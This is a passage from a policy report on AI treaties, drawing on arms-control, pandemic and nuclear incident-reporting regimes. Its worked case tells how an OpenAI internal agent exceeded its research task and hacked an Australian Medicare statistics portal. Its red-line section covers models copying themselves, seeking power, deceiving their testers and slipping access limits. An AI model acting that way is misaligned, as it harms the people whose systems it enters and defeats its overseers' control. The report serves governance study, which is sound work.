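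The negotiators worked by consensus, so one refusal was enough to block agreement. Their last session ended in the early hours of 18 August, according to *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen, 2001). Some analysts believe the talks would have failed even without the American decision, because other governments were holding out for concessions on export controls that the West would not make.

A few weeks later the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small germ factory made from ordinary commercial equipment. Officials said both projects were defensive, and they may well have been. But an inspector who found either one in another country would have had good reason to suspect a weapons programme.

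### The working group in 2026

Verification stayed off the agenda for 21 years. In 2022 the parties created a working group to recommend measures to strengthen the convention, possibly including binding ones. The group's final session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, and a review conference will consider the group's report in 2027.

The group had agreed on about half of its draft report by December 2025, according to CBW Events (2025). By the end of August 2026, delegates had accepted 93.5% of the text, formally or informally. That figure overstates how close they are to a deal, because no part of the text counts until every delegation accepts the whole. At the August session, some delegations also refused to confirm wording they had already accepted in private talks.

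In a dispute remaining from 2001, countries that import biological equipment want to be able to challenge refused export licences, while exporters want to keep the final say. Delegates also disagree about whether any future verification arrangements could be legally binding, and the United States raised questions about this. Iran and Russia have objected to parts of the draft at recent sessions, but most delegations broadly support its direction.

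If the group succeeds, one new body would review advances in science and another would organise technical assistance. The draft provides only for a further working group on verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

### Why chemical weapons were different

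The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Like the biological weapons ban, it prohibits substances based on their intended purpose, but it adds lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. A new nerve agent is illegal even if it isn't on any list, so the schedules can stay short enough for inspectors to use without leaving a gap in the ban.

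Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states first declare their weapons, their old production plants and the industrial sites that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watch the weapons being destroyed and make routine visits to industrial sites, about 240 a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. A party that suspects cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, although it may cover equipment unrelated to the complaint. The organisation's executive council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

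The chemical industry helped make this possible. Its trade associations did not want the public to link them with poison gas, particularly after Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s. They advised the negotiators and hosted trial inspections, which let them work out how to protect secrets. The convention also restricts trade in listed chemicals with states outside it, so American companies lobbied the Senate to ratify it to avoid losing exports. Drug companies had no comparable reason to support the biological protocol, and a single swab from one of their fermenters could reveal a valuable strain.

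Chemical weapons are also easier to count than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, which it must store in guarded depots, and the stock does not grow by itself. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that states had declared. A few bacteria in a vial can become a weapon-sized batch within days or weeks, so no amount of a germ could serve as a threshold like the "significant quantity" used for plutonium.

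The record with undeclared weapons is much worse. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but the organisation's investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine. Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, months after inspectors had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stock. In the convention's first 25 years, no government requested a challenge inspection, partly because governments feared accusing a state and finding nothing.

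### Paying countries to share pathogens

When a new disease appears, drug companies need samples of the pathogen or its genetic sequence to develop tests and vaccines. The country with the outbreak may then have to wait for those products. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO around the start of 2007, after it learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. WHO members responded in 2011 with a scheme that covers only influenza. Manufacturers that use the shared samples contribute money each year and promise a portion of their products in a future pandemic, though there has been no influenza pandemic since to test those promises.

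The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would extend the bargain to other pathogens with pandemic potential. The International Health Regulations already require states to report outbreaks, but not to share samples. Under the new scheme, countries would quickly share both samples and sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make about 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices.

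The Assembly left the details to an annex, and the agreement cannot open for signature until the annex is finished. Negotiators missed their first deadline of May 2026. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that developing countries want manufacturers to sign binding contracts when they get access. The African states have proposed that countries or regions keep control of samples and data, and that companies accept terms from both the WHO and the data's holder before using the samples or data. Countries with large drug industries worry that such conditions would slow research in an emergency.

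Companies may also be able to find a sequence elsewhere, which gives them less reason to pay for it. Pakistan's delegate answered this argument in a November speech quoted in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). The delegate said that finding data somewhere is not the same as timely and lawful access that others can trace, and added, "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back."

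The latest round ended on 13 November 2026 without a finished text. Its Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Governments now aim to submit the annex to the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty states must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026. The negotiations show that many governments expect something in return for disclosure, but not yet whether a reward makes them disclose sooner.

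### What carries over to AI

A red line modelled on Article I would forbid states to develop or keep an AI system for a purpose such as mass killing, however it was built. This rule would outlast any list of models or training methods. But compliance would be hard to check, because the same model, with the same weights, can find software flaws for a bank's security team or for an attacker. Evidence of purpose would have to come from records of how people trained and used the model, or from insiders like Pasechnik.

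Safety research would be particularly hard to inspect because an inspector could mistake it for a violation. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers try to get that help from it, much as biodefence laboratories make small amounts of the agents they are meant to defend against. Governments could also refuse access for the reasons the United States gave in 2001, that a visit might expose military weaknesses or a company's most valuable secrets.

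The chemical treaty combines a broad ban with a short list of things to count, which looks more promising. The AI counterpart could be the chip registry that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. Advanced chips resemble nerve agent stocks because a frontier developer needs a great many of them and they do not multiply. Model weights are more like germs, since a thief can carry them on a drive and copy them easily. Declaring chips could therefore work even where declaring models did not, though it would still provide little information about how the chips were used.

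States would face the same problem with incident reports that Indonesia faced. A state that reports a serious AI incident may damage one of its companies, while much of the benefit goes to other countries that can avoid the same failure. A treaty could offer that state technical help or access to other members' reports. The pandemic talks suggest that negotiators should settle such terms before asking states to ratify. But most countries would have less to bargain with than Indonesia, which held virus samples that foreign laboratories needed. The most useful records of an AI incident will often be on the developer's servers, probably in the United States or China.

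## How would states be made to report AI incidents to each other?

A treaty could require each state to collect incident reports from its developers and pass the serious ones to the countries affected. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident does something similar for radiation that may cross a border, as do the International Health Regulations for disease outbreaks. Some AI laws already require companies to report incidents to a regulator, but apart from the EU's internal arrangements, they don't require the regulator to warn other countries.

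### Nuclear accidents

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark power plant in Sweden when a worker walked past with contaminated shoes. Swedish officials worked out from the wind that the source was probably in the Soviet Union and asked Moscow, which at first denied knowing of any accident. Soviet television announced the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

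The IAEA published guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in January 1985, but they were voluntary. After Chernobyl, governments negotiated a binding convention in a few weeks. It opened for signature on 26 September 1986 and took effect a month later.

The duty to notify applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's radiation safety. The state must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected the time, place and nature of the accident, either directly or through the IAEA. As information becomes available, it must add the facility involved, the likely cause, the amount and make-up of the release, the weather, radiation measurements, and any steps taken to protect people nearby. It must also send updates and answer questions from affected countries. Each party names a contact point that can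 receive warnings at any hour.

The 1986 convention leaves a lot to the judgement of the state that had the accident. It doesn't define how much radiation counts as significant or how many hours "forthwith" allows. The IAEA passes on the reports it receives, but it can't declare that a state should have reported, and states face no penalty for failing to report. The duty to report covers reactors wherever they are, including those in submarines, but not nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states said they would report weapons accidents voluntarily.

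States have rarely had to use the convention, because few accidents since 1986 have sent significant radiation across a border. Japan was in touch with the IAEA within hours of the Fukushima accident in 2011. But when the plant's operator released more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea that April, South Korea complained that it had received no warning. A worse failure came in 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments in the region whether they had had an accident, and none reported one. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, probably to Russia's Mayak reprocessing plant, but Russia denied it.

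Governments also use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990 to explain accidents to the public. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Ratings depend on harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers inside a plant, and the failure of safety systems, even if nobody was hurt. Countries rate their own accidents. Japan first rated Fukushima 4, then raised it to 5 after a week and 7 after a month.

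An AI treaty could use a similar scale, particularly the part that counts failed safeguards, but it should not require states to rate an incident before warning others. After Fukushima, neighbouring countries needed a warning long before anyone could tell how severe the accident was.

### Outbreaks of disease

The International Health Regulations are more precise. The WHO's members rewrote them in 2005, after China concealed the early spread of SARS, and the new version took effect in 2007. It binds 196 states.

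A health ministry that learns of an unusual outbreak must answer four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A state must notify the WHO if the answer to any two of these questions is yes. For a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, it must report even a single case. After receiving an urgent report, the national authorities have 48 hours to assess it and another 24 to notify the WHO.

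The two-out-of-four rule lets a state report before it knows how much harm an outbreak will do. A cluster of unexplained pneumonia may have killed nobody yet, but it meets two of the criteria because it is unusual and may spread abroad.

The WHO can collect information from news reports, laboratories and other governments without waiting for the state concerned to report, then ask that state to confirm it. The state must give a first reply within 24 hours. If it refuses to cooperate and the risk is great enough, the WHO can tell other countries what it knows. In January 2025 the WHO told its members about suspected cases of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, in Tanzania. The health minister denied there was an outbreak, but the president confirmed a case less than a week after the WHO's warning.

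COVID-19 was a much harder test. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a statement on the Wuhan health commission's website about cases of pneumonia. The WHO asked the Chinese government for information the next day and got a reply on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, though some laboratories had sequenced it more than a week earlier. Officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

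The WHO's power to use unofficial reports helped, since it asked China questions within a day of the first public notice. But the WHO couldn't make China answer fully, and it couldn't send its own investigators without permission. An independent panel set up at the request of WHO members concluded in 2021 that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus.

Governments amended the International Health Regulations in 2024. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, and they took effect on 19 September 2025 for states that had not rejected them. The amendments create a "pandemic emergency", a level of alarm above the existing one, and require each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. They also set up a committee to help states comply, but it can't punish a state that reports late.

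### Making a report cheaper than silence

A government that reports an outbreak may lose money at once. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021. Within days, dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa, and South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill at detecting variants. The International Health Regulations require states to justify such restrictions on scientific grounds, but governments under pressure at home often ignore this requirement.

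A treaty can make states more willing to report by raising the chance that a hidden incident is discovered. Suppose reporting a disease outbreak would cost a country $100 million in lost trade and tourism, and hiding it would cost $300 million if others found out. If the chance of discovery is one in four, hiding the outbreak has an expected cost of $75 million, which is cheaper than reporting it. If the chance rises to one in two, the expected cost of hiding it rises to $150 million, and reporting becomes the better choice.

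The WHO can act on unofficial reports, which makes a state more likely to be caught hiding an outbreak. Limits on travel bans would reduce the harm a state suffers for reporting one, if other states obeyed them. A treaty can also reward disclosure with technical help or, as the unfinished Pandemic Agreement would, with a share of vaccines.

Another method, used in aviation, is to protect people who report problems. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and others, and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. The scheme has run since 1976 and now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

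Raising the chance of discovery will be harder for AI incidents. Sweden could measure the radiation from Chernobyl without Moscow's help, and hospitals notice when patients die of an unknown disease. But an organisation may never notice that an AI agent has broken into its systems. A treaty body would depend more on company insiders, security researchers and victims who check their systems carefully. It should therefore have the power to follow up their reports, as the WHO does, and the treaty should protect employees who report incidents.

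### What AI laws already require

The main AI rules differ a good deal on what a company must report and how fast.

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authority | Officials must protect trade secrets and security interests |
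| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | The same kinds of harm, plus serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of weights | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity; 10 for a death; 15 for other harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | As above |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable public authority | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summaries |
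| New York's RAISE Act | Defined much as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Broadly as in California |
| OECD common reporting framework | Set by whoever adopts it | None | Set by whoever adopts it | Set by whoever adopts it |

The AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act itself requires reports "without undue delay". The deadlines in days come from a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories also promise an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028.

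California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and after later amendments it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that one has happened.

The OECD's framework, published in February 2025, is a common form for describing an incident. Using it is voluntary, but anyone who does must complete seven of its 29 items. The items cover such things as what happened, how severe the harm was and which system was involved. The framework could save a treaty's negotiators some work, since reports from different countries are much easier to compare when they contain the same information.

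Most of these rules apply only after grave harm, so they miss some of the most useful warnings. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury or to harm from a catastrophic risk. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The EU code is better because it counts a serious security breach even if nobody has yet been hurt. A treaty meant to warn other countries should do the same.

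### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and did not include chip export controls in it. China's commerce ministry said the two governments held their first AI dialogue during the same round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

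President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), whose summary of the visit's results includes three sentences on AI. According to the summary, the two countries set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, scheduled the next exchange for November 2026, and agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly the same, but it uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and has the next exchange taking place "by" November.

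Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

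*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed the points for the US and China to settle in November. They included which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. A person involved in the talks on the Chinese side told the account that the two governments had left the specifics for the next round because time was very short in September. Bessent's emphasis was different. In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

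It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement after the meeting that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither account mentions a session of the AI dialogue or any progress on the channel. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

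The channel is a political understanding, not a treaty, and would leave out every other country even if it worked well. But it shows that both governments see some value in early warning. They agreed to it while competing hard over AI and arguing about chips, which suggests that incident reporting is one of the easier parts of a treaty to negotiate.

### A worked case: the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Documents released by the Australian parliament show in unusual detail who knew what, and when. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the events in order, in Australian time.

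The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it had been assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it hacked into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

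Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that Services Australia notified Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

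Existing AI laws would probably not have helped. The breach caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, so it doesn't seem to meet California's definition. The EU's rules target models on the European market, and this was an internal model that attacked a website in Australia. Even if OpenAI had reported the breach to California or the EU, neither would have had a duty to tell the Australian government.

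The following clause is an illustration and is not taken from any treaty or proposal. It combines the two-out-of-four test from the health regulations with the two-step report from the nuclear convention.

The treaty would require a developer to notify its national authority within 24 hours of having good reason to believe that a serious AI incident had occurred. An incident would count as serious if it met at least two of four criteria, including at least one of the first two: (a) it caused serious harm or could easily have done so; (b) its effects reached another state; (c) the system acted beyond what its operators had authorised; (d) the same failure could occur in other developers' systems. The national authority would then have a further 24 hours to notify the treaty's secretariat and the contact point of each affected state. The first notice would give the time of the incident, the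 systems affected, what the AI system did, whether the danger continues, and whom to contact. A full report would follow within 30 days. The secretariat would send all parties a summary that left out any detail an attacker could use until the affected state had fixed the weakness.

The Medicare breach would count as serious, even though the harm was limited, because the agent entered the portal without authorisation and its actions reached another state.

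If OpenAI first had good reason to believe this on 12 August, it would have had to tell the American authority by 13 August. This authority might be the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already works with developers on testing. It would have had until 14 August to notify the secretariat and Australia's contact point, which might be the signals intelligence agency. Australia would have heard 27 days before the actual email, through an office staffed at all hours.

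The first notice would have contained roughly what OpenAI eventually put in its email. The model had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without a password. It had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or kept its access. A full report, due by 13 September, would have added the logs, the cause and any other Australian systems involved. Other parties would have received a short warning that an agent on an ordinary research task had hacked a government website, so that their developers could look for similar behaviour.

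The clause would not have shortened most of the delay, because 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before the date by which OpenAI had recorded the incident. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident gives it no reason to look for incidents, and could reward it for looking slowly. The treaty would need a separate rule requiring companies to record what their agents do on outside networks and to check those records within a set time, perhaps a week for agents that lack normal safeguards.

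The clause also assumes that the American authority would be willing to report. It may be willing when the victim is an ally like Australia. But if the agent had broken into a Chinese ministry, American officials might have wanted to find out first whether the Chinese government had noticed, and the Chinese government might have refused to believe that the break-in was an accident. A 24-hour limit would give American officials less time to hesitate, and a record of prompt notices would make their explanation easier to believe.

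### Objections to compulsory reporting

Governments will not want to report accidents involving military or intelligence systems, because a notice might reveal what a system can do or which networks it was meant to enter. The nuclear convention avoided this problem by making reports of weapons accidents voluntary, and an AI treaty would probably have to make a similar exception. The exception should be narrow, because armed forces buy the same models as everyone else, and exempting every model a defence ministry uses could exempt most frontier models. A state could also describe an incident's effects on another country without explaining the purpose of the system that caused it. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher cited by EconoTimes, thinks American and Chinese cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

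Companies worry more about volume. Agents often exceed their instructions, and a developer that fears a fine may report every case. The authority's staff could then miss an important report. The illustrative clause is meant to limit this by covering only incidents that caused or nearly caused serious harm, or that had an effect abroad. An agent that deletes the wrong file in its own company's office wouldn't qualify. But phrases such as "could easily have done so" are vague, so the parties would have to publish examples and revise them as cases came in. Minor incidents could go into a quarterly summary using the OECD's form. Some over-reporting is probably worth accepting in the first years, because nobody yet knows which small failures come before large ones.

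Lawyers may advise a company to say as little as possible, since a notice could help someone sue it. Governments could have the same worry, although no state brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl. A treaty could require courts and regulators not to treat a prompt notice as an admission of fault. Victims could still use the logs and other evidence to prove their case. The protection should not cover late or false notices, because it would then protect the behaviour the treaty is meant to stop. American aviation regulators similarly do not waive penalties for deliberate violations.

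Reports could also help attackers. A description of how an agent got into a server shows the next intruder how to do it, and a secretariat that stored such descriptions for many countries would be an obvious target for spies. Security researchers handle a similar problem by telling the owner of a faulty system first and publishing the details after a fixed period, often 90 days. The same order would suit a treaty, because the affected state needs the technical details immediately, while other states can usually manage with a general warning. The secretariat could leave the full reports with the two countries concerned and hold only the summaries.

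This does not work when the weakness is in the model itself. If a particular kind of prompt bypasses a widely used model's safeguards, every country that uses the model is affected, and the developer may need weeks to fix it. Copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded may be impossible to fix. The developer's national authority would then have to choose between warning everyone, including potential attackers, and leaving users exposed without their knowledge. Negotiators could let the authority withhold the details for a short, fixed period, but should require it to tell the other parties at once that a serious weakness exists.

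## How can a red line be written so that a breach can be recognised?

Governments learn from incident reports about failures that have already happened, but red lines should prevent the worst failures. A treaty can enforce a red line only if governments that distrust each other can agree on whether someone has crossed it. The proof they would need depends on whether the line forbids a use of AI, a behaviour or a capability.

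### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

A red line on use restricts what people may do with AI. The usual example is a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated the principle at the Security Council two years later, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Testing a model cannot reveal a breach, because the same model could summarise radar data for an officer or order the launch itself. The evidence would come from the design of the command system, written orders and insiders' accounts. No nuclear power lets rivals see inside its command system, so proof might come only from a leak, or after a launch.

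Even with access, inspectors could struggle to tell whether an officer had weighed the machine's advice or merely approved it. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that experts raised this problem at the Athens Roundtable, a yearly meeting on AI and law. Other bans on use are easier to enforce. For example, an AI-generated image of child abuse is itself evidence of a breach, although that evidence exists only once the harm has been done.

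A red line on behaviour restricts what an AI system does, whoever is using it. For example, it could ban a system from copying itself to another computer without permission. Copies of the weights on unauthorised machines would show a breach, as would logs of the transfer. Testers can also look for this behaviour before release by giving a model the chance to copy itself inside a sealed-off network. They may find evidence before any harm occurs, but a clean result shows only that the model did not copy itself in that test.

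*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, contrasts self-copying with "power-seeking", which is harder to define. A persuasive answer gives a system a little more influence, and an agent may seek more computing power just to finish its task. The essay suggests forbidding actions that leave a system with "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", but this rule would still prohibit an agent from installing a useful program at its user's request. The essay recommends listing what is clearly allowed and clearly forbidden, then working through specific cases to shrink the grey area between them.

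A red line on capability restricts what a system could do, such as give substantial help to someone making a pathogen. The evidence comes from tests, which can reveal a breach before anyone is hurt, and this is a great advantage when the harm is an epidemic. But testers have to use a model's performance under artificial conditions to predict what strangers could do with it, so mistakes are likely.

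Bans on capabilities can also prohibit good uses. To stop fraud, a treaty could forbid people from using AI to impersonate others, or require systems never to claim to be human. It could also forbid systems that can clone a voice from a short recording. This ability would be simple to test for, but the ban would outlaw software that restores speech to people who have lost it.

### The Beijing statement

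In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Those who signed the resulting statement included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five lines:

- **Copying and improvement.** No system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people have explicitly approved this and helped.
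- **Power.** No system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

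A red line that bans AI systems from being able to do something can cover far more systems than one that bans them from doing it. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 caused no serious financial loss, so it would not have breached a ban on carrying out cyberattacks that cause such loss. A ban on being *able* to carry them out might cover that agent and most other frontier models of 2026. The Beijing statement uses "able to" for copying, cyberattacks and deception, but not for power-seeking. A treaty's drafters would have to choose deliberately between the two wordings for each red line.

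The red line on deception protects the tests for the other red lines. It is also the hardest to police, because a model that completely deceived its testers would pass the test for deception too.

The scientists wanted developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. Governments would register large training runs, and international auditors would check each country's rules. Countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. But IDAIS set no numerical thresholds and did not define words such as "substantially", "unduly" and "serious".

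### The Global Call and its deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, began at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. It urged governments to agree on red lines, and have them in operation with strong means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 Nobel or Turing prize winners and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Among the signatories are OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the Chinese developer Z.ai, and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

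Governments have reached no such agreement, and the deadline is less than four weeks away. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported from a summit in Barbados that on 23 November 2026 Guterres asked them to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. Even if they meet his timetable, they will be almost a year late. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

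The campaign's detailed plan was more modest than its public appeal. It hoped that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or willing governments would issue a joint statement to launch them. Guterres's request suggests that even this has not happened yet. The campaign held six workshops in five countries, and says the same six concerns came up at each: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. But people who attend such workshops probably favour red lines already, and agreeing on a list of dangers is easier than agreeing on thresholds.

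The text that people signed contains no specific red line. Critics within the AI safety field objected that this made it little more than a call for good regulation. They found the examples on the campaign's website just as vague, because most set no clear point at which a government would have to act. The same template would also fit a ban on AI that threatens many people's jobs, which many signatories would oppose. The critics also feared a later dispute when signatories discovered they had supported different things. In a 2026 speech published by the United Nations, Guterres used "red lines" broadly enough to include a general rule that humans must make the high-stakes decisions in justice, health care and policing.

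One of the organisers replied that including a specific line would probably have made the project fail, and that even the core team was unsure about the wording. On this view, diplomats and scientists should negotiate the lines, and a technical body should keep the detailed definitions up to date. The organiser also argued that a threshold can be useful even if it is somewhat arbitrary. Nuclear regulators use such thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues cite the American regulator's goal for new reactors, which is a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year.

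The reply is a reasonable defence of a campaign, which needs signatures, but most of the work of writing a treaty would remain. The signatures show support for having red lines, but very little about where people would put them. The comparison with reactors is also limited, because engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, while nobody can yet make a similar estimate for a large AI model.

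### What the Athens Roundtable found workable

In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met privately for several hours at the Athens Roundtable, held in London, to discuss how to define and enforce red lines. They included staff of AI companies, national institutes and international organisations. The Future Society, which organised the event and helped launch the Global Call, describes the results as ideas with notable support, not as a full consensus.

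For dangerous capabilities, participants favoured uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task alone, how well they do it with an AI system's help, and sometimes how well the system does it by itself. A threshold can then be set on the difference AI makes. Participants also wanted warning levels below the red line that would trigger tighter restrictions, but they did not say where to set them. They strongly agreed that testers should be independent of the industry.

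A red line for self-improvement is harder to write. AI systems already help to build their successors, and their share of the work grows gradually, so any limit will look arbitrary. OpenAI still set one in its 2025 Preparedness Framework. The framework's critical level includes AI that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. This definition is precise, but by the time anyone had measured several months of such progress, the models would be several generations further on. The framework therefore adds an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms the best human researchers, though this is harder to measure.

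A few of the red lines discussed in London avoid this difficulty because they forbid particular designs. One would ban systems that update their own weights while in use, and another would deny advanced models direct control of the hardware that runs them. An inspector could check either from a system's configuration, before any harm occurs and without guessing what the model might do. But such rules quickly become outdated, and some participants doubted that restrictions on access would work, since a capable model might find a backdoor or persuade a person to help.

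Participants disagreed about how much quantified proof a red line should require. Several warned that manipulation harms people slowly and in different ways, so governments that insist on such proof might never act. Measurable thresholds probably suit weapons and cyberattacks better. For weapons, some participants would ask courts to apply the existing conventions to AI instead of writing a new treaty. However, those conventions define breaches by purpose and would still need a test for AI models.

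### Turning one line into treaty text

The Beijing red line on weapons forbids AI that would "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". To make a breach recognisable, a drafter would have to settle six things. The numbers below are only illustrations.

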